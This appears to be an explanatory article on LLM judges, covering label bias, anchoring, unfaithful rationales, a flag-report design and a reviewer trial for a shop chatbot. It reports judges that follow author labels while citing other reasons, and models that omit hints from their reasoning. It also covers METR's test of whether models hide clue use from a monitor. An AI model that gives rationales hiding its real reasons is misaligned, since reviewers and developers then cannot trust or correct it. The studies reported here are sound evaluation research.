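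Mentioning a label in a rationale doesn't show that the label influenced the choice either. For the factual answers, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma in 25%, yet these labels barely changed which answers they chose.

Someone who can't check an explanation of light scattering may sensibly trust a physicist's, and a recent answer may be more up to date. But if a judge prefers an answer for either reason, its rationale should give that reason instead of claiming that the text is clearer.

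The six judges were old models by 2026, but source labels also mattered in other studies. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models judged literary style. They chose the AI-written text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% when it was labeled as AI-written and 65.7% when it was falsely labeled as human. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate scientific papers that came with different statements about AI use. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings, but there was some evidence of lower ratings when the statement named an AI agent or author.

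### Five ways to label the same summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) also examined how rationales change when the verdict stays the same. The study tested five small open models as judges on a new set of 1,000 summaries, under five conditions. In most tests, the same LLM had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed one to an LLM and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the source.

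| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The labels that the experiment treats as correct |
| Flip | The same labels swapped |
| Placebo | Official-looking badges that convey nothing about quality |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise |

To measure how far verdicts followed the labels, the researchers compared each labeled condition with the blind one:

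label share = movement toward the label / (movement toward the label + movement away from it + movement into ties)

This share hides the size of the movement. If only two verdicts in 1,000 changed and both followed the label, it would be 100%.

Without labels, Gemma chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. With the "Truth" labels, which credited that summary to an LLM, Gemma chose it all 1,000 times. With the labels swapped, a judge that favored the LLM label should have switched to the second summary, but Gemma still chose the first 800 times. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but not through a simple preference for one of them.

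The evidence about rationales is weaker. For verdicts that stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the labeled and blind rationales differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). The average difference was 0.75 to 0.81. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula, so it is hard to believe that two defenses of the same choice differed this much. The researchers also checked whether each rationale was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label or of the other one. Even the most susceptible judge's rationales matched the favored label only about 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

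### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps.

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, but gives no verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only these notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores to rank the summaries and justifies the ranking from the notes.

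The researchers compared this with an ordinary prompt and with one that only listed the four criteria. The ranges below cover the five judges.

| | Ordinary prompt | Listed criteria | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
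| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |

Fixing the evidence made the verdicts far more stable, but the last row shows a likely reason. A judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels, but it could never identify the better text. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a tie was usually the right answer here. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method works when one text is better.

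The first row also needs careful interpretation. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral chose the first summary all 1,000 times under both the "Truth" and the swapped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts in the reveal condition. Perhaps seeing a correction was enough to make it change its answer, regardless of the labels.

Judges were more easily swayed by padding when the prompt listed the criteria than when they were given the ordinary prompt. Asking a biased judge for reasons on each criterion may therefore give it more places to justify its preference.

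Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a stricter version on 1,500 pairs of answers where people had preferred one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 made 24,000 judgments on these pairs.

| Agreement with people | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Evidence and verdict in one response | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from fixed evidence alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
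| Separate notes on each answer, then a verdict from the notes | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Judges that decided from fixed evidence alone also changed their verdicts more often when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Claude changed its verdict in 18.9% of comparisons, up from 10.9% with ordinary judgment, and GPT-5 in 15.9%, up from 8.3%. Singh suggests that the notes omit distinctions or preserve the influence of the order, and that the judge can't correct the notes without seeing the answers.

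The two studies are compatible. Singh removed the original answers before the verdict, while Tapwal and colleagues, in the prompt they print, kept the summaries and told the judge to rely on its notes. Singh also didn't test misleading labels, and Tapwal and colleagues didn't measure whether verdicts on clearly unequal summaries were right. Some of the fall in agreement may come from extra ties, which could never match the human choice.

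Asking a judge for evidence while it can still see the answers doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. It increased Claude's output by about 46% and gives the reviewer passages to check. But it doesn't guarantee a faithful rationale because, as Singh points out, a reasoning model may decide before it writes the evidence, even if the verdict comes last.

### A second judge that sees the first verdict

A first judge's report can mislead a second judge that receives it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from values below 4, the threshold for accepting a text.

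Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced the share of texts they accepted by 22 and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one story, an earlier score of 3.9 lowered the new score about as much as one of 1.0 did. The prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

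The researchers also had GPT-4.1 recheck labels in a company's system for screening message campaigns. Of 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it didn't see the old label and only 25 when it did. In a separate set, they showed it a deliberately wrong label, and it adopted that label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without seeing it. All the labels it was shown in these tests were wrong, so the results show how much harm a wrong first verdict can do but not whether seeing first verdicts is harmful overall.

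A warning to ignore the earlier information prevented the average loss of accuracy in the second set, but didn't reduce the effect on numerical scores in another test. It is safer to withhold the first verdict, as the JEV system does when it escalates a pair to GPT-6. If the second judge has seen the first one's verdict, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) uses a second model to audit a judge's reasoning for bias. This can catch a bias only if the reasoning reveals it, but source labels rarely appeared in the rationales that Marioriyad and colleagues collected.

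### Correct concerns from a biased judge

OpenAI's critique models sometimes failed to state flaws they had detected. A biased judge can do the opposite and state a real flaw that didn't determine its verdict. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that cite documents. A citation can support a statement even if the model added it afterwards to justify what it had already written.

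The judge's real reason may not matter to a reviewer deciding on one flag. If the deadline in the returns policy is 30 days, an answer that gives 60 days is wrong whatever led the judge to flag it. The bias matters for the answers the judge doesn't flag.

Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 answers from its chatbot and 1,000 from its staff, and each set contains 100 wrong deadlines. The judge sees who wrote each answer and is stricter with the chatbot, so it flags 80 of the chatbot's mistakes and 40 of the staff's. Reviewers check all 120 flags against the policy and find every one correct, so they have no reason to doubt the judge. But 60 customers get a wrong deadline from the staff without anyone noticing, and the shop concludes that its chatbot makes twice as many mistakes. Reading the rationales more carefully wouldn't help, so the shop would have to swap the author labels on a sample of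 answers and see whether the flags change, or keep the author's identity out of the prompt.

Asking the judge about its reasons isn't a reliable way to learn the real ones. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) placed hints in questions for 11 models, in more than 9,000 test cases. The models almost never mentioned the hints on their own but acknowledged noticing them when asked, which doesn't show that they relied on them. When Mehta required the models to report hints, they also reported hints that didn't exist, and their answers became less accurate.

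### Are unfaithful rationales still useful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the usual test is too harsh, because a model may omit a hint when its written reasoning is incomplete rather than misleading. In some settings, allowing more computation raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint to up to 90%. Marioriyad and colleagues asked their judges for a brief explanation, so some omissions may be due to lack of space. But a reviewer who reads only that explanation still doesn't learn about the label.

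The strongest evidence that unfaithful reasoning can be informative comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR gave models math problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, and examined their chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning they wrote before answering. The models often failed to mention simple clues. But when the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, METR found only three responses out of 21,272 in which a model might have hidden that it used the clue. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, recognized 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

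These results probably don't carry over to a judge's rationale. A judge can use a simple cue like a source label without writing anything down. In METR's test, the use of even a simple clue could be detected, because the correct answer to a very hard problem would appear without the work needed to reach it. But a rationale like "A is clearer" reads the same whether the judge compared the texts or followed the label.

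*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the common assumption that a chain of thought makes a model interpretable. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale can suggest a possible reason or help with annotation, but that neither amounts to explaining the decision. It adds that people have the same weakness and can give convincing reasons for choices that experimenters secretly altered. A human reviewer's stated reasons for upholding a flag may therefore not be the real reasons either.

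Both sides can be right, because a rationale has several uses. Faithfulness matters little when the reviewer can check the concern against a source. It matters more for a complaint about tone, which is useful only to the extent that the judge assessed the tone. It matters most to someone trying to correct the judge. If the judge rejected the refund answer because a chatbot wrote it, but cited its tone as the reason, a developer could rewrite the tone criterion many times without removing the bias.

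## A worked design for a flag report, and how to test it

A judge's rationale may not give the real reason for its verdict, so a good flag report should let the reviewer decide without relying on it. Suppose the online shop wants such a report for its chatbot, which an LLM judge assesses on accuracy, completeness, policy and tone. The shop should define these dimensions so that they don't overlap, or one mistake will raise two flags. Here, accuracy means the facts match the shop's documents and the customer's order, and policy means the chatbot did only what it is allowed to do. Stating the wrong refund deadline is an accuracy fault, while promising to waive the deadline would be a policy fault.

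### The fields of the report

For the refund answer, the report could look like this.

| Field | Filled-in example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The customer's question and the chatbot's full answer | At once |
| Dimension | Accuracy | At once |
| Marked passage | "within 60 days of delivery" | At once |
| Evidence | Returns policy, section 2: "Customers may claim a refund within 30 days of delivery. Loyalty members have 60 days." Customer record: not a loyalty member | At once |
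| Reviewer's answer | Fault, no fault or can't tell | The reviewer fills it in |
| Other faults | "Is anything else wrong with this answer?" | The reviewer fills it in |
| Concern | The answer gives this customer 60 days instead of 30 | After the reviewer answers |
| Verdict | Inaccurate, serious | After the reviewer answers |
| Confidence | 90% | After the reviewer answers |

The reviewer needs the whole conversation because a passage can mean something different in context. The dimension and the marked passage show the reviewer where to look, and the evidence lets them check the flag quickly. The evidence field contains the full section of the policy and the customer's status, because a judge that chose its own quotation could cite the 30-day rule against a loyalty member. Software should copy the policy section and the status from the shop's records and confirm that the marked passage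 appears in the chatbot's answer. The judge should select the passage and evidence before it gives a verdict, while it can still see the answer.

The question about other faults is there because a precise flag can draw attention away from the rest of the answer. It comes before the judge's concern so that the reviewer doesn't treat the case as closed.

The concern, verdict and confidence stay hidden until the reviewer has answered because, in Google DeepMind's main experiment, the judge's mistakes misled people less when they saw only evidence. These fields then provide a second opinion. The concern is limited to one sentence because a longer rationale could persuade the reviewer without adding anything to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of an AI's explanations also reported relying on it more, while those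 who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that using evidence makes people rely less on the AI.

The passage and evidence look different for each dimension.

| Dimension | Marked passage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "within 60 days of delivery" | Returns policy and customer record |
| Completeness | A "[missing]" tag | Returns policy: "The customer pays return postage." |
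| Policy | "I've approved an exception for you" | Chatbot rules: "Only staff may approve exceptions." |
| Tone | "As I already told you" | Style guide: "Never blame the customer." |

A style guide can't settle a flag about tone, so the shop could give each tone flag to two reviewers and record any disagreement instead of forcing a single answer.

If an answer has faults on two dimensions, the reviewer gets two flags, which could make them less likely to override a wrong one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single piece of AI advice based on several kinds of input with separate advice for each kind, and people who saw the separate advice overrode wrong advice less often. That study split advice by kind of input rather than by quality dimension, so its result is a reason to test separate flags rather than abandon them.

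Hiding the verdict also achieves less here than in DeepMind's experiment, where the judge had found some sentences accurate and others inaccurate. In a queue of flags, the judge has found fault with every item, so reviewers will soon guess the hidden verdict. The shop could mix in answers that passed, each with a correct passage and its evidence in the same layout. Reviewers would then have to read the evidence to know whether there was a fault.

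### Should the reviewer answer before seeing the verdict?

Showing the verdict first is simpler, because the reviewer only has to confirm or correct it. But *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that reviewers end up rubber-stamping it. The machine's answer anchors people who see it before forming an opinion, and under time pressure they tend to believe it. If the team then uses their corrections to improve the judge, the judge learns partly from its own mistakes.

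Dietz's companion article, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, cites an experiment as evidence that people who see the system's assessment first usually agree with it blindly. That claim goes further than the experiment did. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a fictitious AI's assessment of each case, which in the third case contradicted all the witnesses. One group judged each case first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then judged the case.

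| Third case, with wrong advice | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or changing the advice | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the wrong advice | 10 of 74 | 15 of 76 |

The first row shows a strong anchoring effect. But the people who judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the wrong advice, and the remaining difference in the second row was not significant. Few people in either group accepted the advice outright. The other wrong answers must have been "medium", which 67 of the 150 people chose, so the advice seems to have caused doubt more often than agreement. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had similar results. People were again more accurate before they saw wrong advice, but judging first did not significantly change how many accepted the advice or how accurate they were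 after seeing it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a clearer benefit, though not for answering first alone. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click before seeing the suggestion. The researchers pooled these last three designs, which they call cognitive forcing because they push people to think for themselves.

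| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

On questions the AI got wrong, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those without an AI. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a short delay might work as well as asking people for an answer. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

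A study of video labeling suggests that withholding the judge's suggestions might make reviewers slower and less likely to agree with one another. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and labeled each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos with an AI's suggested segments and five without. They took 146 seconds per video with suggestions and 190 without. Their agreement with one another was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

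As with the judge's marks in translation review, people may have agreed more because the same wrong suggestions influenced them. Gutiérrez and colleagues argue against this because labels made with and without suggestions matched a consensus about equally well (0.64 and 0.63). But half of the annotators behind each consensus had seen the suggestions, so if the suggestions misled them, the consensus would have shifted too. Ruling out this influence would take an independent set of labels.

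These results favor asking the shop's reviewers for an answer before they see the judge's verdict, but only if the software saves that answer. Otherwise, when a reviewer sees a wrong verdict and changes a correct "no fault" to "can't tell", the benefit of the independent answer is lost. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should examine disagreements between the person and the AI. The shop could send these cases to a second reviewer, who would see both answers without knowing which was the judge's.

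### Dietz's alternative: people write the criteria

Dietz instead proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and that the judge only look for it. She calls each piece of relevant information a nugget. Her prototype for creating and using nuggets works as follows.

1. An expert reads real outputs in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, and highlights important passages or writes notes.
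2. The expert classifies each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. An LLM rewrites the highlight or note as a question in a standard form, which the expert can edit. In Dietz's example, a note about rising crime due to the popularity of avocados becomes a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico.
4. The expert clicks "Check Impact" to see which outputs the judge would match to the nugget, with quotations and grades from 1 to 5. If the wording catches too much or too little, the expert changes it.
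5. The judge checks every output for every nugget and records a grade and the supporting text.
6. The expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems, changes the weights of the categories if necessary, and checks that low-ranked systems really do leave out useful information.

The LLM may improve a nugget's wording but may not propose new nuggets, so every criterion comes from something a person highlighted or wrote before seeing the judge's assessment.

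For questions about returns, the shop's expert might write that an answer must give the correct deadline for this customer, should say who pays the postage, and should avoid promising an exception. These criteria work well for omissions, because the judge can report that it found nothing about postage.

Each nugget applies to only one question, however, and customers keep asking new ones, so the method would suit the shop's 50 most common questions better than unusual complaints. Tone is also hard to divide into pieces of information. The judge can still match a nugget wrongly, for example by accepting "60 days" because the answer mentions a deadline. Someone has to check a sample of the matches, which brings back the problem of reviewing a judge's proposals, although each proposal is narrower and comes with a quotation.

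Dietz presents a prototype and doesn't measure whether experts using it take less time, miss fewer faults or resist anchoring better than people who correct a judge. The shop could use her method to write the criteria for common questions and still use the flag report when the judge finds a must-have nugget missing or wrong.

### What the reviews would cost

The following figures are invented. Suppose the judge flags 200 of the 2,000 answers the chatbot gives each week. Reviewing a flag takes 1.5 minutes with the report, and a full review without it takes 5 minutes. The shop also gives full reviews to 20 of the flagged answers and 50 of the unflagged ones, choosing both groups at random. The weekly total is

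200 × 1.5 + 20 × 5 + 50 × 5 = 650 minutes

If every flagged answer got a full review instead, the total would be

200 × 5 + 50 × 5 = 1,250 minutes

The report saves 600 minutes, or 48%. The saving depends almost entirely on reviewers needing only 1.5 minutes. If they needed 2.5, the total would be 850 minutes, and at 4.5 there would be no saving. Mixing in 40 answers that passed, to disguise the verdict, would add 60 minutes, and sending disagreements to a second reviewer would add more.

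Short reviews can also miss faults. Suppose 8% of the flagged answers, or 16, contain a second fault that the judge didn't name, such as a wrong payment time. If full reviews catch these faults and short reviews never do, the 20 full reviews will find 1.6 of them on average, and 14.4 will reach customers. The shop would save 600 / 14.4, or about 42 minutes, for each fault it missed. That saving would justify missing a slightly wrong payment time, but not an answer that sends a customer's card details to the wrong address. If the question about other faults led reviewers to notice half of the 14.4, the saving per missed fault would double to 83 minutes.

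One week's 20 full reviews can't reveal much about second faults. With 16 such faults among the 200 answers, the sample has a 17% chance of containing none. The shop should combine several months of results before deciding that short reviews are safe.

The 50 unflagged answers show what the judge misses. If two of them are faulty, the best estimate is that 4% of the 1,800 unflagged answers are faulty, or 72 a week. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 9 to 247. Even if all 50 were fine, there could still be about 100 faulty answers among the 1,800. The shop should not audit only the answers on which the judge was least confident, because that would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

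### Correcting the judge's totals with a human sample

The full reviews can also correct the judge's count of faulty answers. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a method in which the judge rates every item and people rate a random sample. Teams often use such a sample only to check that the judge agrees with people, then discard it. Kim uses it to adjust the result:

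corrected total = judge's total + Σ (human rating − judge's rating) / π

The sum covers the items that people rated, and π is the probability that an item was sampled. Dividing by π weights each rated item to represent the others like it.

In the shop's case, a faulty answer counts as 1 and a good one as 0, so the judge's total is 200. Suppose the full reviews find that 4 of the 20 flagged answers are fine and 2 of the 50 unflagged ones are faulty. A flagged answer had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so the 4 false alarms stand for 40. An unflagged answer had a 1 in 36 chance, so the 2 missed faults stand for 72. The corrected total is

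200 − 4 × 10 + 2 × 36 = 232

The judge flagged 10% of the answers as faulty, and the corrected figure is 11.6%. The margin of error is wide, roughly 100 answers either way, mainly because the unflagged sample is small.

The technical name for this estimator is doubly robust. It normally gives a valid result if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right. Here the shop sets the probabilities itself, so the correction works on average even if the judge is poor. A better judge makes the corrected total more precise. Kim expresses this as

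1 / n* = (1 / N) × [1 + (1 − π) / π × (1 − R²)]

where N is the number of items the judge rates, R² the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, and n* the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a judge. The formula assumes that every item has the same chance π of a human review. With 2,000 judge ratings and an R² of 0.7, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 would be alone. With an R² of 0.1, the team would need about 182. Adding more judge ratings helps less and less, because the number of human ratings can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in the first case.

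The shop can further reduce the number of human ratings it needs by reviewing more answers on the dimensions where the judge is least reliable. In Kim's calculations, this saves at most about 13% compared with sampling all groups at the same rate when the judge's reliability differs greatly between groups, and barely 2% when the difference is moderate. The saving is larger compared with a badly balanced plan. In Kim's example of two groups of 500 items, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3, the plan that needs the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, while a badly balanced plan with the same precision takes 195 in total.

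The method treats the human ratings as correct. A reviewer who has seen the flag report may copy the judge's mistake, and the correction would then miss it. The full reviews should therefore go to someone who hasn't seen the report, with the 20 flagged and 50 unflagged answers mixed together and unmarked. Even then, the method corrects only the totals and can't identify which of the other 1,750 unflagged answers are faulty.

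### A trial of three displays

Before adopting the report, the shop should test whether it saves time and what it does to reviewers' mistakes. Three displays would be enough.

| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| No report | The conversation and a searchable copy of the policy |
| Verdict first | Every field of the report at once |
| Evidence first | The passage and evidence, then the remaining fields after answering |

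Suppose 30 reviewers each handle 40 answers in every display. The software randomly assigns answers to displays and rotates the order of the displays. Because each reviewer uses every display, we can compare the same person's results across displays. At the times assumed above, the trial takes each person a little over five hours.

Two specialists first decide what is wrong with each answer, without seeing the judge's output. In each set of 40, the judge's flag is right for 32 answers and wrong for 8. The wrong flags should be real false alarms from the judge where possible, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The shop can plant others, for example by pairing a correct answer with an outdated policy. It shouldn't plant many more than the judge normally produces, or reviewers will become unusually suspicious.

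The wrong flags should include both trivial and serious errors, because reviewers may not catch the serious ones more often. *Putting a human in the loop* found that people monitoring an algorithm's estimates adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of those with smaller errors.

Eight of the 32 correctly flagged answers should also contain a fault outside the named dimension, such as missing postage in an answer flagged for accuracy. The share of these extra faults that reviewers find shows whether the report narrows their attention too much. The software records the time from opening each answer to the final decision, including any time spent searching the policy.

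The display without a report is necessary because reviewers also make mistakes on their own. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted samples by their proportion of dark and light cells. When an AI gave wrong recommendations, people who saw them made errors in 32% to 35% of cases. People without the AI made errors in 4% of cases on the same kind of sample, so nearly all of the difference was due to the wrong advice.

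With 8 wrong flags for each of 30 reviewers, the trial yields 240 decisions on wrong flags per display. If reviewers accept 40% of wrong flags with the verdict first and 25% with the evidence first, about 150 independent decisions per display would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the extra 90 are a sensible margin.

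The shop should also decide in advance how much extra time it will spend to reduce errors. Suppose the evidence-first display takes 20 seconds longer per flag, or 67 minutes a week for 200 flags. If 40 of those flags are wrong, and reviewers accept 25% of the wrong ones instead of 40%, the display prevents six mistaken corrections a week. That is about 11 minutes of extra review for each one prevented, which is worthwhile if repairing one takes longer. Reviewers' preferences are a poor substitute for this calculation, because in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

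### Measuring reliance in the trial

To measure reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, compare people's answers before and after the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer already matches the advice, since nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining cases give two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces in full. The formula for relative AI reliance (RAIR) is

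RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

and the formula for relative self-reliance (RSR) is

RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose two reviewers each see 100 flags, 60 correct and 40 wrong. Each reviewer's first answers are right on 40 of the correct flags and 30 of the wrong ones, and neither reviewer changes an answer that matches the judge's.

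| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the judge | 77% | 77% |
| Switched to the judge's view after disagreeing | 27 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| RAIR | 15 / 20 = 75% | 20 / 20 = 100% |
| RSR | 18 / 30 = 60% | 23 / 30 = 77% |
| Final answers that are right | 73% | 83% |

The top two rows correspond to the agreement fraction and switch fraction, two common measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses. Both measures are the same for the two reviewers, although B used the advice much better. A gained 15 right answers from the judge's advice and lost 12, and a net gain of 3 was hardly worth the time the second look took.

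The shop needs both ratios because a display can improve one while worsening the other, and a combined score could hide this. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples accepted more good advice than people given explanations based on features alone (a higher RAIR), but resisted less bad advice than people given no explanation (a lower RSR).

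These ratios leave out the ten wrong flags on which A's first answer already agreed with the judge. Those mistakes affect customers just as much, so the shop should also report overall accuracy. It should count "can't tell" answers separately, because they are neither right nor wrong but still create work.

In the trial, the shop can calculate RAIR and RSR only for the evidence-first display, because reviewers who see the verdict first never give an answer of their own. Asking them for one would provide the missing data but remove the feature that the trial is supposed to test. Even in the evidence-first display, the ratios measure only the effect of revealing the concern, verdict and confidence, because the marked passage and evidence may already have influenced the first answer. To measure the effect of the whole report, the shop has to compare how often reviewers make the right decision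 in each display, separately for right and wrong flags.
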